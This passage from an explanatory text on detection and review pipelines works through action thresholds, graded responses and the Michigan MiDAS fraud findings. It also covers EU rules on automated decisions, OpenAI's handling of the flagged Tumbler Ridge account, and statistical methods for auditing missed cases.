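In the combined method, staff checked all the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then searched unflagged cases. Of the 27 states and districts that started at or above the 6% threshold, this method brought 26 below it, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for flags alone. Where both the combined method and risk scores alone succeeded, using risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much. Flags alone fell short in places like Massachusetts, where too many errors left no trace in the documents.

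Much of that advantage follows from the assumptions. An hour of checking flags corrects 12 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 7.7 errors. An hour of ordinary checking covers six parts of cases and would correct the errors in only three, even if all six contained errors. The assumed times are plausible. In one state's trial, experienced staff took under 5 minutes to check a case's income and about 7.5 minutes for a broader check. But nobody has yet measured how often a language model's flags on SNAP files are right.

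The 80% PPV may matter less than it seems. If a quarter of the parts that staff check contained an error, ordinary checking would correct 0.75 errors an hour. Checking flags would correct as many with a PPV of only 8%, about the same as that of the running example's detector. Chohlas-Wood's sensitivity tests varied nine other assumptions but not the PPV. In those tests, the number of places where flags alone succeeded changed the most, ranging from 14 to 27 depending on which kinds of error the model could detect.

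The simulated staff also perform better than the reviewers in the experiments above. They sometimes fail to correct a real error, but they always dismiss a false flag. If actual staff confirmed 40% of false flags, as the deferring reviewer does, some households would lose benefits that the original caseworker had calculated correctly. The combined method also doesn't search a flagged case any further, so an error that the model overlooked stays in the file. This is partly why the District of Columbia missed the target. It had to remove about 57% of its erroneous payments, and the combined method removed 55%. Chohlas-Wood recommends first comparing AI flags with human assessments, then running pilots to measure how quickly and accurately staff resolve the flags.

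## Deciding what to do with a flagged case

In the running example, a case has an 8.3% chance of being real after the detector flags it, 62% after an independent second test flags it too, and 96% after an independent reviewer confirms it. Whether any of these figures is high enough to act on depends on the action. A bank can reasonably text a customer about a payment that is probably legitimate, but it shouldn't accuse her of fraud on the same evidence.

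### The action threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that a case is real, $H$ the harm of acting against a harmless case, and $M$ the harm of failing to act on a real one. Acting does an average harm of $(1-p)H$, and not acting does $pM$. Acting is therefore better when

$$(1-p)H<pM\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{H}{H+M}$$

The fraction on the right is the action threshold, the probability above which a response does more good than harm. Suppose that missing a real case does 1,000 points of harm:

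| Response | Harm to a harmless case | Action threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking the case again | 1 | 0.1% |
| Suspending the account | 50 | 4.8% |
| Reporting the account holder to the police | 500 | 33% |
| Severe punishment | 10,000 | 91% |

The last row follows the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11.

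Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so nobody has to measure either one on its own. The formula can also be used to infer the ratio from a policy. A company that suspends every account its detector flags will suspend 11 harmless accounts for each harmful one. It is acting as if missing a harmful account were at least 11 times as bad as suspending a harmless one, even if nobody there has compared the two.

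### Graded responses

The formula compares one response with doing nothing, and assumes that the response prevents all the harm. Most institutions can choose between several responses, each of which prevents only part of it. The next table keeps the harm of a miss at 1,000 points and adds invented figures for how well each response works:

| Response | Harm to a harmless case | Share of the harm prevented | Best when the probability is |
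| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 0% | below 1% |
| Pausing the account for a day | 5 | 50% | 1% to 10% |
| Suspending the account | 50 | 90% | 10% to 83% |
| Reporting the holder to the police | 500 | 99% | above 83% |

A harsher response is worthwhile only if the additional harm it prevents outweighs the additional harm it does. Suspending an account instead of pausing it does 45 more points of harm if the case is harmless and prevents 400 more if it is real, so suspension is the better choice when the probability that the case is real is above 45/(45 + 400), or about 10%. Having a milder response available raises the threshold for the harsher one, which would be 5.3% if suspension were the only option.

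With these figures, a flag from the detector alone justifies a pause, a second flag justifies a suspension, and a reviewer's confirmation justifies a police report. The system can respond early to weak evidence because a mistaken pause does little damage.

OpenAI uses a scale like this for attempts to obtain sexual material involving children. According to Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, OpenAI responds to a first flag by removing the conversation, showing a warning and pausing the user's access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure and a report to the police. A child-protection worker whose ordinary questions keep setting off the detector could go through the same steps as an offender, so a person should read the conversations before OpenAI takes the harsher steps.

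OpenAI also said that a new image classifier cuts the number of images needing review by 48% while finding about as many abusive ones. With about as many correct flags and only 52% as many flags in total, the PPV has nearly doubled, which agrees with the company's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. But the PPV could have doubled from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%, and those figures would justify very different responses.

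### When another test is worth the delay

*The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, a 1980 paper by the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, extended the action threshold to decisions about further tests. A doctor who suspects a disease can do nothing, treat the patient at once, or test first and treat only if the result is positive. Testing is best when the probability of disease is in a middle range. If the test is harmless, a patient below that range would be too unlikely to have the disease to justify treatment even after a positive result, and a patient above it would be too likely to have the disease to go untreated even after a negative result. The more harm the test does, the narrower the range.

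Suppose a test has sensitivity $s$ and false-positive rate $q$, and does harm $t$ through its cost or discomfort. Testing first then does an average harm of

$$t+p(1-s)M+(1-p)qH$$

Setting this equal to the harm of doing nothing, $pM$, gives the lower end of the range. Setting it equal to the harm of acting at once, $(1-p)H$, gives the upper end:

$$p_{\text{lower}}=\frac{qH+t}{qH+sM}\qquad p_{\text{upper}}=\frac{(1-q)H-t}{(1-q)H+(1-s)M}$$

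For the running example's second test, $s$ is 90% and $q$ is 5%. If the test does 1 point of harm, and suspension does 50 but prevents all the harm the account would otherwise do, the range runs from 0.39% to 32%. A newly flagged case, at 8.3%, falls within the range and should get the second test before anyone suspends the account. A case flagged by both tests, at 62%, is above the range, so the company should suspend the account without waiting for a third test of the same quality.

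Waiting for the test result is more dangerous if the harm could happen first. If half of the real cases would cause harm before the result arrived, the upper end of the range in which the company should wait would fall from 32% to 7.8%. A flagged case with an 8.3% chance of being real would then be just above the range, so the company should suspend first and test afterwards. A pause during the test is often better than either option, since it prevents some of the harm and barely affects a harmless user.

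A test is also a waste if the decision would be the same whatever the result. After both tests, an independent reviewer would dismiss 162 real cases and about 475 harmless ones, so a dismissed case still has a 25% chance of being real. In the table of graded responses, 25% is well within the range for suspension. The company would therefore suspend the account whatever the reviewer concluded, and would use the review only to decide whether to call the police.

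Many people would think it wrong to keep an account suspended after a reviewer had cleared it. Those people probably think a wrong suspension does more than 50 points of harm. If the harm were above about 140 points, the reviewer's dismissal would change the response from a suspension to a pause.

### Whether a high probability justifies blame

So far we have judged a response only by whether it does more good than harm. Some philosophers and lawyers argue that blame and punishment require more than this, however high the probability of guilt. Their standard example comes from L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. The organisers issued no tickets, so nothing distinguishes those who paid from those who climbed the fence. The organisers sue one spectator, chosen at random.

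There is a 50.1% chance that he didn't pay. Civil courts usually require the claim to be more likely true than not, so the organisers seem to have proved their case. By the same reasoning they could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid. Most people find that unjust, and many still do if only ten people paid and the probability is 99%.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed an explanation in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). They call a belief sensitive if one would probably not have held it had it been false, which is unrelated to a detector's sensitivity. If the spectator had paid, the attendance figures would have been almost the same and the court would still have found against him. A belief based on the testimony of a witness who saw him climb the fence would be sensitive, because the witness would probably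 not have said so if he had paid.

Their argument is about incentives. Someone at the gate who knows the court will rely on attendance figures has no legal reason to pay, because paying would hardly change the evidence against him. They don't think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake, since that could mean accepting more wrong verdicts to satisfy a philosophical definition.

Sensitivity, in the philosophers' sense, distinguishes two kinds of automated evidence that can have the same PPV. A risk score such as COMPAS uses a person's record from before the predicted crime, so it would be the same whether or not they went on to commit one. A message detector responds to what the person wrote, and most harmless messages would not have set it off. Its flag is therefore sensitive, even though it may be only 8.3% likely to be right. Sensitivity can thus be required in addition to a high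 probability, but not instead of it.

Martin Smith gives a different explanation in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* (2018). Evidence gives a conclusion what he calls normic support if a case where the evidence is true but the conclusion is false would be abnormal and so require an explanation. If a witness says the spectator climbed the fence and he didn't, there must be an explanation, such as that she lied or mistook him for someone else. If 990 of 1,000 people didn't pay and the spectator did, no explanation is needed, because he was just one of the ten who paid.

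Smith's distinction is hard to apply to a detector's flag, because it is unclear whether a false flag would need a special explanation. Engineers can sometimes explain a false positive, as when an AI-text detector flagged a published book as machine-written. But they also expect 9,990 wrong flags in a million cases, and may find any particular one no more surprising than a losing lottery ticket. DNA evidence raises the same difficulty. A chance match with a stranger may need no special explanation, yet courts rely heavily on DNA matches.

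Others hold that a high enough probability is sufficient. Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that all evidence is probabilistic. Witnesses are sometimes wrong too, and a court that believes a witness who is right 90% of the time but rejects a 99% probability based on statistics will make more errors. If 990 of 1,000 spectators didn't pay, finding against everyone produces ten wrong verdicts, compared with 990 for finding against nobody.

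David Kaye replied to Cohen in 1979 that the true probability is lower than 50.1%, because the organisers' failure to bring better evidence is a reason to doubt them. This argument is convincing when they could easily have found a witness, but less so when no better evidence exists. Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan's *Legal Probabilism* (2019) gives a more general but qualified defence of treating proof as a matter of probability.

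This disagreement matters little to the designer of a detection system in most cases, because both sides would usually want more evidence about the particular case, which makes the conclusion both more probable and more specific. They disagree when no such evidence can be found. In those cases, the argument from incentives is a strong objection to penalties, which are meant to give people a reason to obey, but a much weaker objection to checks and short pauses, which protect people without accusing anyone.

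### Michigan's automated fraud accusations

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claimants' reports with employers' reports. If the two differed, the system could flag the claimant and issue a finding of fraud without anyone at the agency looking at the case.

A federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. Claimants had ten days to answer. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking because they no longer received benefits. If someone didn't reply in time, the system treated this as grounds for finding fraud.

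The software itself created some discrepancies. It could spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, so someone who had worked for the first month and then lost the job appeared to have been earning while claiming benefits. Failing to reply was also weak evidence of dishonesty. An honest person who had gone back to work might be as likely to miss the message as a dishonest one, in which case the likelihood ratio for not replying would be about 1.

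The agency demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and collected the money by taking tax refunds and part of people's wages. For a $1,000 overpayment with the maximum penalty, a wrongly accused claimant would lose $5,000, while a missed fraud would cost the state $1,000. Counting only those losses, the action threshold is a fraud probability of 5,000/6,000, or 83%.

The agency stopped issuing fully automated findings in 2015. An early review of about 22,000 of them found that 93% were wrong. The agency later reviewed a larger set, which also included findings in which staff had some part:

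| Fraud findings, 2013 to 2015 | Reviewed | Wrong | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 15% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 56% |

About 44,000 findings were wrong in all. In those cases the accusation of fraud and the penalty had no proper basis, though the claimant may still have been overpaid by mistake.

The odds that a finding was right were about seven times higher when staff were involved. This difference doesn't measure how much they helped, because they may have handled different kinds of cases, and nobody counted the real frauds they dismissed. Even with their involvement, the PPV was far below 83%. Automation bias may partly explain this, but staff who see only the same mismatched records as the software would also repeat many of its errors.

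By 2017 the agency had refunded about $21 million, but the refunds came years later and couldn't undo everything claimants had lost while they were without the money. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process, and the state then agreed to a $20 million settlement.

### Legal limits on automated decisions

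European law restricts decisions like those of MiDAS. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids organisations from making decisions solely by automated means if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

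Adding a person who approves everything does not satisfy the rule. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, a German credit agency calculated people's probability of repaying a loan, and banks made the final decisions. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the banks drew strongly on it. A company whose reviewers defer to the detector might therefore be in the same legal position as a company with no reviewers.

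Article 22 contains no error rate or action threshold. However accurate a system is, the article allows it to make minor decisions alone but in principle not major ones. A short pause on an account probably affects most people too little to be covered, but losing an account needed for work might be covered.

The EU's AI Act has a more specific rule for remote biometric identification, such as the face recognition that police use on crowds. Article 14(5) forbids acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate, so many of the systems' main users may be exempt.

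The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law has postponed it to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

It matters that the reviewers judge each case separately. In the running example, the queue contains 500 harmless cases, and requiring two independent reviewers to confirm a case leaves about one wrong confirmation. Two deferring reviewers who each confirm 40% of harmless cases would leave about 80 even if their errors were independent, and up to 200 if the second repeats the first one's mistakes.

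### The Tumbler Ridge account

European rules on automated decisions mainly concern people whom a system wrongly accuses. The opposite error received far more public attention in Canada in 2026. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for conversations about gun violence.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the company's response to the flag in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the user's account but did not contact the police because, O'Leary wrote, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

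According to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), which relies on Wall Street Journal reporting, about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the conversations. Some saw an imminent risk of serious harm and recommended telling the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI has denied that particular executives were involved in the decision.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant, and then herself. Another 27 people were injured. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which it shared with them.

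### How OpenAI changed its criteria

OpenAI's decision in June 2025 depended on whether there was credible and imminent planning. Under the newer criteria that O'Leary described, OpenAI refers a user to the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk, even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June account to the police if it discovered the account today.

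By her account, OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with experts several months before the letter, and so before the shooting. She did not say whether anyone had applied the new criteria to accounts the company had already closed. The owner of a closed account may be as dangerous as before, but the account is easy to forget because no one can use it to break more rules. An institution that lowers its threshold should therefore review the cases that fell just short of the old one. CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) reports that OpenAI was later asked to do this.

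O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of repeat offenders and periodic checks of the thresholds that the automated systems use. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes the full sequence. Automated tools flag a conversation. Trained staff read it in context and can dismiss the case, close the account or pass the case on. A small share of cases goes to a deeper investigation that assesses the risk by structured criteria. The company tells the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

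In October 2026 OpenAI added steps between doing nothing and closing the account. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats.

They don't fill the gap between closing an account and calling the police, where the June 2025 decision fell. The table of graded responses is based on the assumption that suspension prevents 90% of the harm. This is plausible for a fraudster who needs the account to commit the fraud, but not for someone who can attack a school without it. Closing that person's account mainly stops the company's product from helping with the attack, and may also keep the company from noticing that the danger is growing.

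### The apology and the lawsuits

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in a letter dated 23 April. He said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

The family of a girl whom Van Rootselaar had shot sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March, and victims' families then filed seven suits in California. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that staff and students who had been at the school filed 30 more in September. According to *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026), Eby blamed the new suits on OpenAI, saying it had walked away from mediation.

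The province itself sued OpenAI on 21 September. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province wants its recovery costs and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. A judge might have to decide what the referral criteria should be.

In November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss 41 suits. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. OpenAI says the American constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots and that it had no duty to warn the police. California requires psychotherapists to protect people whom a patient threatens, but OpenAI argues that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also says none of the account's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

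If that is true, it explains why the old criteria, which focused on planning, did not lead to a referral. It is weaker evidence that the danger was low, because someone can be dangerous without naming a target, and the new criteria account for this.

*오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (정, 2026), a Korean lawyer's column, notes that OpenAI admits it closed the account and didn't tell the police. The plaintiffs have yet to establish in court how specific the conversations were, who made the decision, or whether a report would have prevented the killings. The column adds that a company may still have a legal duty to report a case that falls short of its own threshold.

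It also describes a paradox in which a company that searches for dangerous conversations may bear more responsibility than one that never looks, which could discourage companies from looking. A company that reports users too readily may violate their privacy. Missed attacks and privacy breaches don't directly harm the company unless a court or regulator makes it pay for them. The company would set its threshold for action too low if courts made it pay only for missed attacks, and too high if they made it pay only for privacy breaches.

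Canada has no law that requires AI companies to report threats, according to The Next Web. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities when they have information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, but it isn't settled whether a chatbot is a hosting service. Suspicion is a much lower standard than "imminent and credible risk".

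### Warnings about false reports

Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told CityNews that stricter reporting would lead to more wrongly flagged users. He cited parents caught up in automated searches for child abuse images over a photo of their child in the bath, and innocent people who struggled to get off no-fly lists. These examples show that false reports can do lasting damage, but they don't show how many false reports stricter reporting would produce.

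Police also have limited time, so a wrong report can do more harm as the number of reports grows, because each one takes time from the others. A YouTube executive told a British inquiry into the murder of three girls in Southport in 2024 that reporting all the hate speech the site removes would be impractical (LBC, *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*). Apparent planning of an attack is far less common than hate speech, so this is a poor argument against reporting the most serious threats.

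*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the consequences of one report. OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers, and the FBI told Brazil. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag. He denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's side of the conversations. The report may have saved a child if the accusation is true, but if it is false, the report led to an innocent man being held in custody, a far greater harm than losing an account.

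### Why one disaster can't set the threshold

The reviewers in June 2025 had to judge the account without knowing what would happen, though after the shooting it seems obvious that OpenAI should have told the police. The detector's success in flagging this real case is relevant to its sensitivity, but the decision to report an account depends on PPV, the share of accounts like it that lead to an attack.

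Suppose an attack does 100,000 points of harm, closing the account prevents 5% of that, and telling the police prevents 30%. A police report then prevents 25,000 more points of harm than closing the account if the case is real. If it is harmless, the report does 450 more points of harm, as before. Reporting is the better choice above 450/(450 + 25,000), or 1.8%, which is one attacker in about 57 similar accounts. Whether OpenAI's reviewers were above or below that depends on how many similar accounts they had seen:

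| Similar accounts, one of which leads to an attack | Chance for each account | Extra harm from wrong reports | Extra harm prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 5% | 8,550 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 450,000 | 25,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.005% | about 9 million | 25,000 |

These values are invented, and many people would put the harm of a school shooting much higher. If it were set at 10 million points, reporting would be right if there were 1,000 similar accounts but still wrong if there were 20,000. Whatever the value, the decision also depends on the number of similar accounts and the share of attacks that a report would prevent. Even after a report, the police might have visited Van Rootselaar and found no grounds to act.

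"Similar" also needs a definition. The employees who recommended a report had read the conversations and may have seen something that set this account apart from most accounts flagged for violence. If one in 20 of the accounts that worried them this much led to an attack, they were right to press for a report, even if the figure for all flagged accounts was one in 20,000. Judging their recommendation fairly would require knowing how often staff had made similar recommendations and what those users went on to do.

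OpenAI has not published these numbers. The only count it has given is more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo points out that the company did not say how many conversations these came from, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that the company did not say how many chats it ended or how many accounts it banned or paused.

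Referrals are rare: O'Leary wrote that hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's products, so 200 referrals a quarter is at most about one per million users. This also limits the share of harmless users whom the company reports by mistake. But the PPV is still unknown. If 150 of the 200 people were dangerous, it is 75%, and if two were, it is 1%. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots and links to two news reports, but two reports are far too few to show whether the PPV is high or low.

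OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to America's clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, about 300 times as many per quarter as the referrals for violence. But it gives no figure for accounts that staff reviewed for violence.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, beginning in early 2027, but has not committed to including the number of accounts reviewed. It is also contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about its policies, practices and chatbot's exchanges with Van Rootselaar, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). People outside the company cannot tell whether the new criteria are too strict or too loose unless they can see how many similar accounts its staff reviewed and what became of those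 users.

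## Checking whether the whole pipeline works

Even a company with full access to its own records rarely learns what became of the cases it cleared. Some of those cases were real, and nobody can say how well a pipeline works without estimating how many. The next table shows where the running example's million cases end up after the detector, the independent second test and one independent reviewer:

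| Outcome | Cases | Real cases | Share real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not flagged by the detector | 989,110 | 100 | 0.01% |
| Cleared by the second test | about 9,580 | 90 | 0.9% |
| Dismissed by the reviewer | about 637 | 162 | 25% |
| Confirmed by the reviewer | about 673 | 648 | 96% |

The pipeline confirms 648 of the 1,000 real cases, so its sensitivity is 65%.

Suppose auditors establish the truth about all 1,310 cases that reached the reviewer. They find that 810 were real and that the reviewer confirmed 648 of them, so they report a sensitivity of 80%. This is the reviewer's sensitivity, not the pipeline's, because the audit excludes the 190 real cases that the detector and the second test missed. The auditors also report a false-positive rate of 5%, because the reviewer confirmed 25 of the 500 harmless cases. The whole pipeline wrongly confirms 25 of 999,000 harmless cases, or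 0.0025%.

Statisticians call this error verification bias. It arises when investigators check the true status of only some cases, and the test results influence which ones. It usually doesn't distort the PPV, so the auditors would correctly find that 96% of confirmations are right. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, predictive values stay unbiased if only the test result determines which cases get checked, but they can be biased if other information also affects the choice. For example, auditors who checked only confirmations that had been appealed would probably overestimate the error rate.

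### The Begg-Greenes correction

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983. It uses the checked cases to estimate what share of flagged cases are real and what share of unflagged cases are real, and then applies those shares to all the cases. If there are $F$ flagged and $U$ unflagged cases, and the shares among the checked ones are $p_F$ and $p_U$, then

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{F\,p_F}{F\,p_F+U\,p_U}$$

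To measure the running example's detector, auditors might check a random tenth of the flags (1,089) and a random hundredth of the unflagged cases (9,891). On average, they would find 90 real cases among the flags and one among the unflagged cases. Counting only the checked cases gives a sensitivity of 90/91, or 99%. The formula scales the 90 up to 900 and the one up to 100, which gives the true sensitivity of 900/1,000, or 90%.

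The correction assumes that, among cases with the same test result, the decision to check a case does not depend on whether it is real. That holds if the auditors choose at random, but it fails badly if, among unflagged cases, they check only those with a complaint. In the earlier example, 200 of the 10,000 cases with a complaint were real and the detector missed 20 of those 200, so about 0.2% of the unflagged cases with a complaint were real. Applying that share to all 989,110 unflagged cases would give an estimate of about 2,000 misses instead of 100, and a sensitivity of 31%.

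If the auditors recorded which cases had a complaint and checked some cases with and some without one, they could apply the correction separately to each group. They can't do this if an analyst picked cases on a hunch and kept no record of it. The statistician Todd Alonzo treats verification bias as a missing-data problem because the true status is missing for some cases, and every correction assumes something about why it is missing.

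A pipeline's own records can't replace these checks. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence*, describe how Levy and Kass analysed a three-stage screen for bacteria in urine, in which only people who tested positive went on to the next stage. Levy and Kass could estimate the prevalence and specificity only by assuming that they knew the sensitivity.

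### Sampling the unflagged cases

The estimate of 90% was based on a single real case among 9,891 unflagged items. A random sample of that size has a 37% chance of containing no real cases, which would make the corrected sensitivity 100%. It has about an 8% chance of containing three or more, and three would make the sensitivity 75%.

Auditors can find more of the missed cases by sampling from the unflagged cases with the highest scores. If half of the detector's 100 misses are in the top 1% of unflagged scores, that group has 50 real cases among 9,891, and a sample of 2,000 from it would contain about ten. Under the bell curves used earlier, about 40 of the misses would be in that group, so assuming half is only slightly optimistic.

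Real misses may be more spread out across the range of scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* looked back at Norwegian women whose breast cancer was found between screening rounds. The software had given 45% of their mammograms its highest score, which is meant for roughly the top tenth of examinations.

Auditors who sample some groups more heavily than others have to weight the results. Each sampled case stands for the number of cases in its group divided by the number sampled:

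| Unflagged cases | Number | Sampled | Each stands for | Real cases expected in the sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 1% of scores | 9,891 | 2,000 | 4.9 | 10 |
| The rest | 979,219 | 8,000 | 122 | 0.4 |

Ten real cases in the top group represent about 50 misses. Without weights, an auditor would conclude that 10 in 10,000 unflagged cases are real, and would therefore estimate 989 misses in all and a sensitivity of 48%.

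The larger group remains a problem. About two thirds of the time, the auditors would find no real case in their sample of those 8,000, and the estimate would be 50 misses instead of 100. By the rule of three, the group could still contain up to 367 real cases. Finding one in the sample would add 122 to the estimate. So the targeted sample is good for learning which kinds of case the detector narrowly misses, but auditors learn little from it about cases the detector rates as entirely harmless.

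Auditing the later stages takes much less work. Rechecking all 637 cases that the reviewer dismissed could recover up to 162 real ones, more than the detector missed in the entire pool. A random sample of 1,000 cases that the second test cleared would contain about nine real ones.

### Follow-up, outside reports and planted cases

Some missed cases become known without an audit, for example when cardholders dispute fraudulent payments or patients develop symptoms. Follow-up covers every case instead of a sample, but it takes time, and a problem found later may not have existed when the detector examined the case.

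In breast screening, an interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-read the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%). In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-read 46 cases and classed 17% as clear misses, 41% as showing nothing and the rest as showing faint signs. Radiologists who know that a cancer appeared later may see signs that they could not fairly have been expected to notice at the time.

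Outside reports, like the police announcement that led OpenAI to Van Rootselaar's second account, are useful because they don't depend on the detector. Engineers can use them to estimate sensitivity without searching through unflagged cases. In the running example, the full pipeline would confirm about 130 of the 200 real cases with a complaint, which gives a sensitivity of 65%, with a 95% interval from about 58% to 72%.

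The estimate is right only if the cases people complain about are as easy to catch as the others. They may be easier to catch because the harm is obvious. The estimate can also be biased in the opposite direction. If the company closes harmful accounts before they hurt anyone, nobody complains about those accounts, and the complaints come mostly from victims of the accounts it missed.

Engineers can test the whole pipeline by inserting planted cases at the start, like those used to train and measure reviewers in the previous sections. If they insert 200 known real cases, the pipeline should confirm about 130, and the engineers can see where each of the others dropped out. But engineers usually take planted cases from those the pipeline has confirmed in the past. The detector can already catch cases of that kind, so the test will overestimate the share of real cases that the pipeline confirms.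 Cases from outside reports make a fairer test.

### When the auditor can be wrong

All these methods need a reference standard, and often the only one available is another person's judgment. The effect of that person's errors depends on how common the target is in the group they examine.

An auditor with the same error rates as the independent reviewer would confirm 80% of real cases and 5% of harmless ones. In a random sample of 10,000 unflagged cases, this auditor would report about 500 real cases, when there is only one. Scaled up to all unflagged cases, that would give an estimate of nearly 50,000 misses instead of 100. Correcting for the auditor's false-positive rate wouldn't help much, because an error of 0.1 percentage points in that rate would change the estimate by about 1,300 cases.

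A second, more thorough check makes this manageable. In the sample of 2,000 high-scoring unflagged cases, the auditor would pick out about 108, of which eight are real. Investigators could examine those 108 fully, for instance by contacting the people involved. Multiplying the eight real cases by 4.9 gives about 40 misses, and dividing that by the auditor's sensitivity of 80% gives 50, the correct number for that group.

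The same auditor's errors distort the estimate much less when the auditor checks confirmed cases. The auditor would agree with about 520 of the 673 confirmations, giving an apparent PPV of 77% instead of the true 96%. The Rogan-Gladen formula recovers the true value, since (77.2% − 5%)/(80% − 5%) is 96%. The formula works well here because most of these cases are real.

The formula assumes that the auditor's errors are independent of the reviewer's. An auditor who sees the same evidence and knows what the reviewer decided might agree with all 673 confirmations, and the measured PPV would be 100%. Errors the auditor shares with the reviewer make a pipeline look better than it is, while independent errors make it look worse. Auditors, like reviewers, should therefore judge cases blind and look for new evidence. Letting them answer "cannot tell" also helps, because forcing a verdict on those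 cases hides how uncertain the measured error rates are.

### Figures to track over time

A pipeline that worked well at its launch can get worse as people change their behaviour or engineers change the software. The number of flags and their PPV are the easiest figures to follow, but several different changes can have the same effect on them:

| What has changed | Flags | PPV of flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
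| Nothing | 10,890 | 8.3% |
| Twice as many real cases | 11,780 | 15% |
| False-positive rate up from 1% to 1.1% | 11,889 | 7.6% |
| Half as many real cases | 10,445 | 4.3% |
| Detector catches 45% of real cases instead of 90% | 10,440 | 4.3% |

A rise of about a thousand flags could mean that the target has become twice as common or that the detector has become slightly worse, and the PPV shows which. The last two rows are harder to tell apart, because the number of flags and the PPV look the same whether offenders have learned to evade the detector or half of them have gone away. A manager who sees only those two figures may report that misuse is falling when the detector is just missing more of it. Telling the difference requires planted cases, outside reports or samples of unflagged cases.

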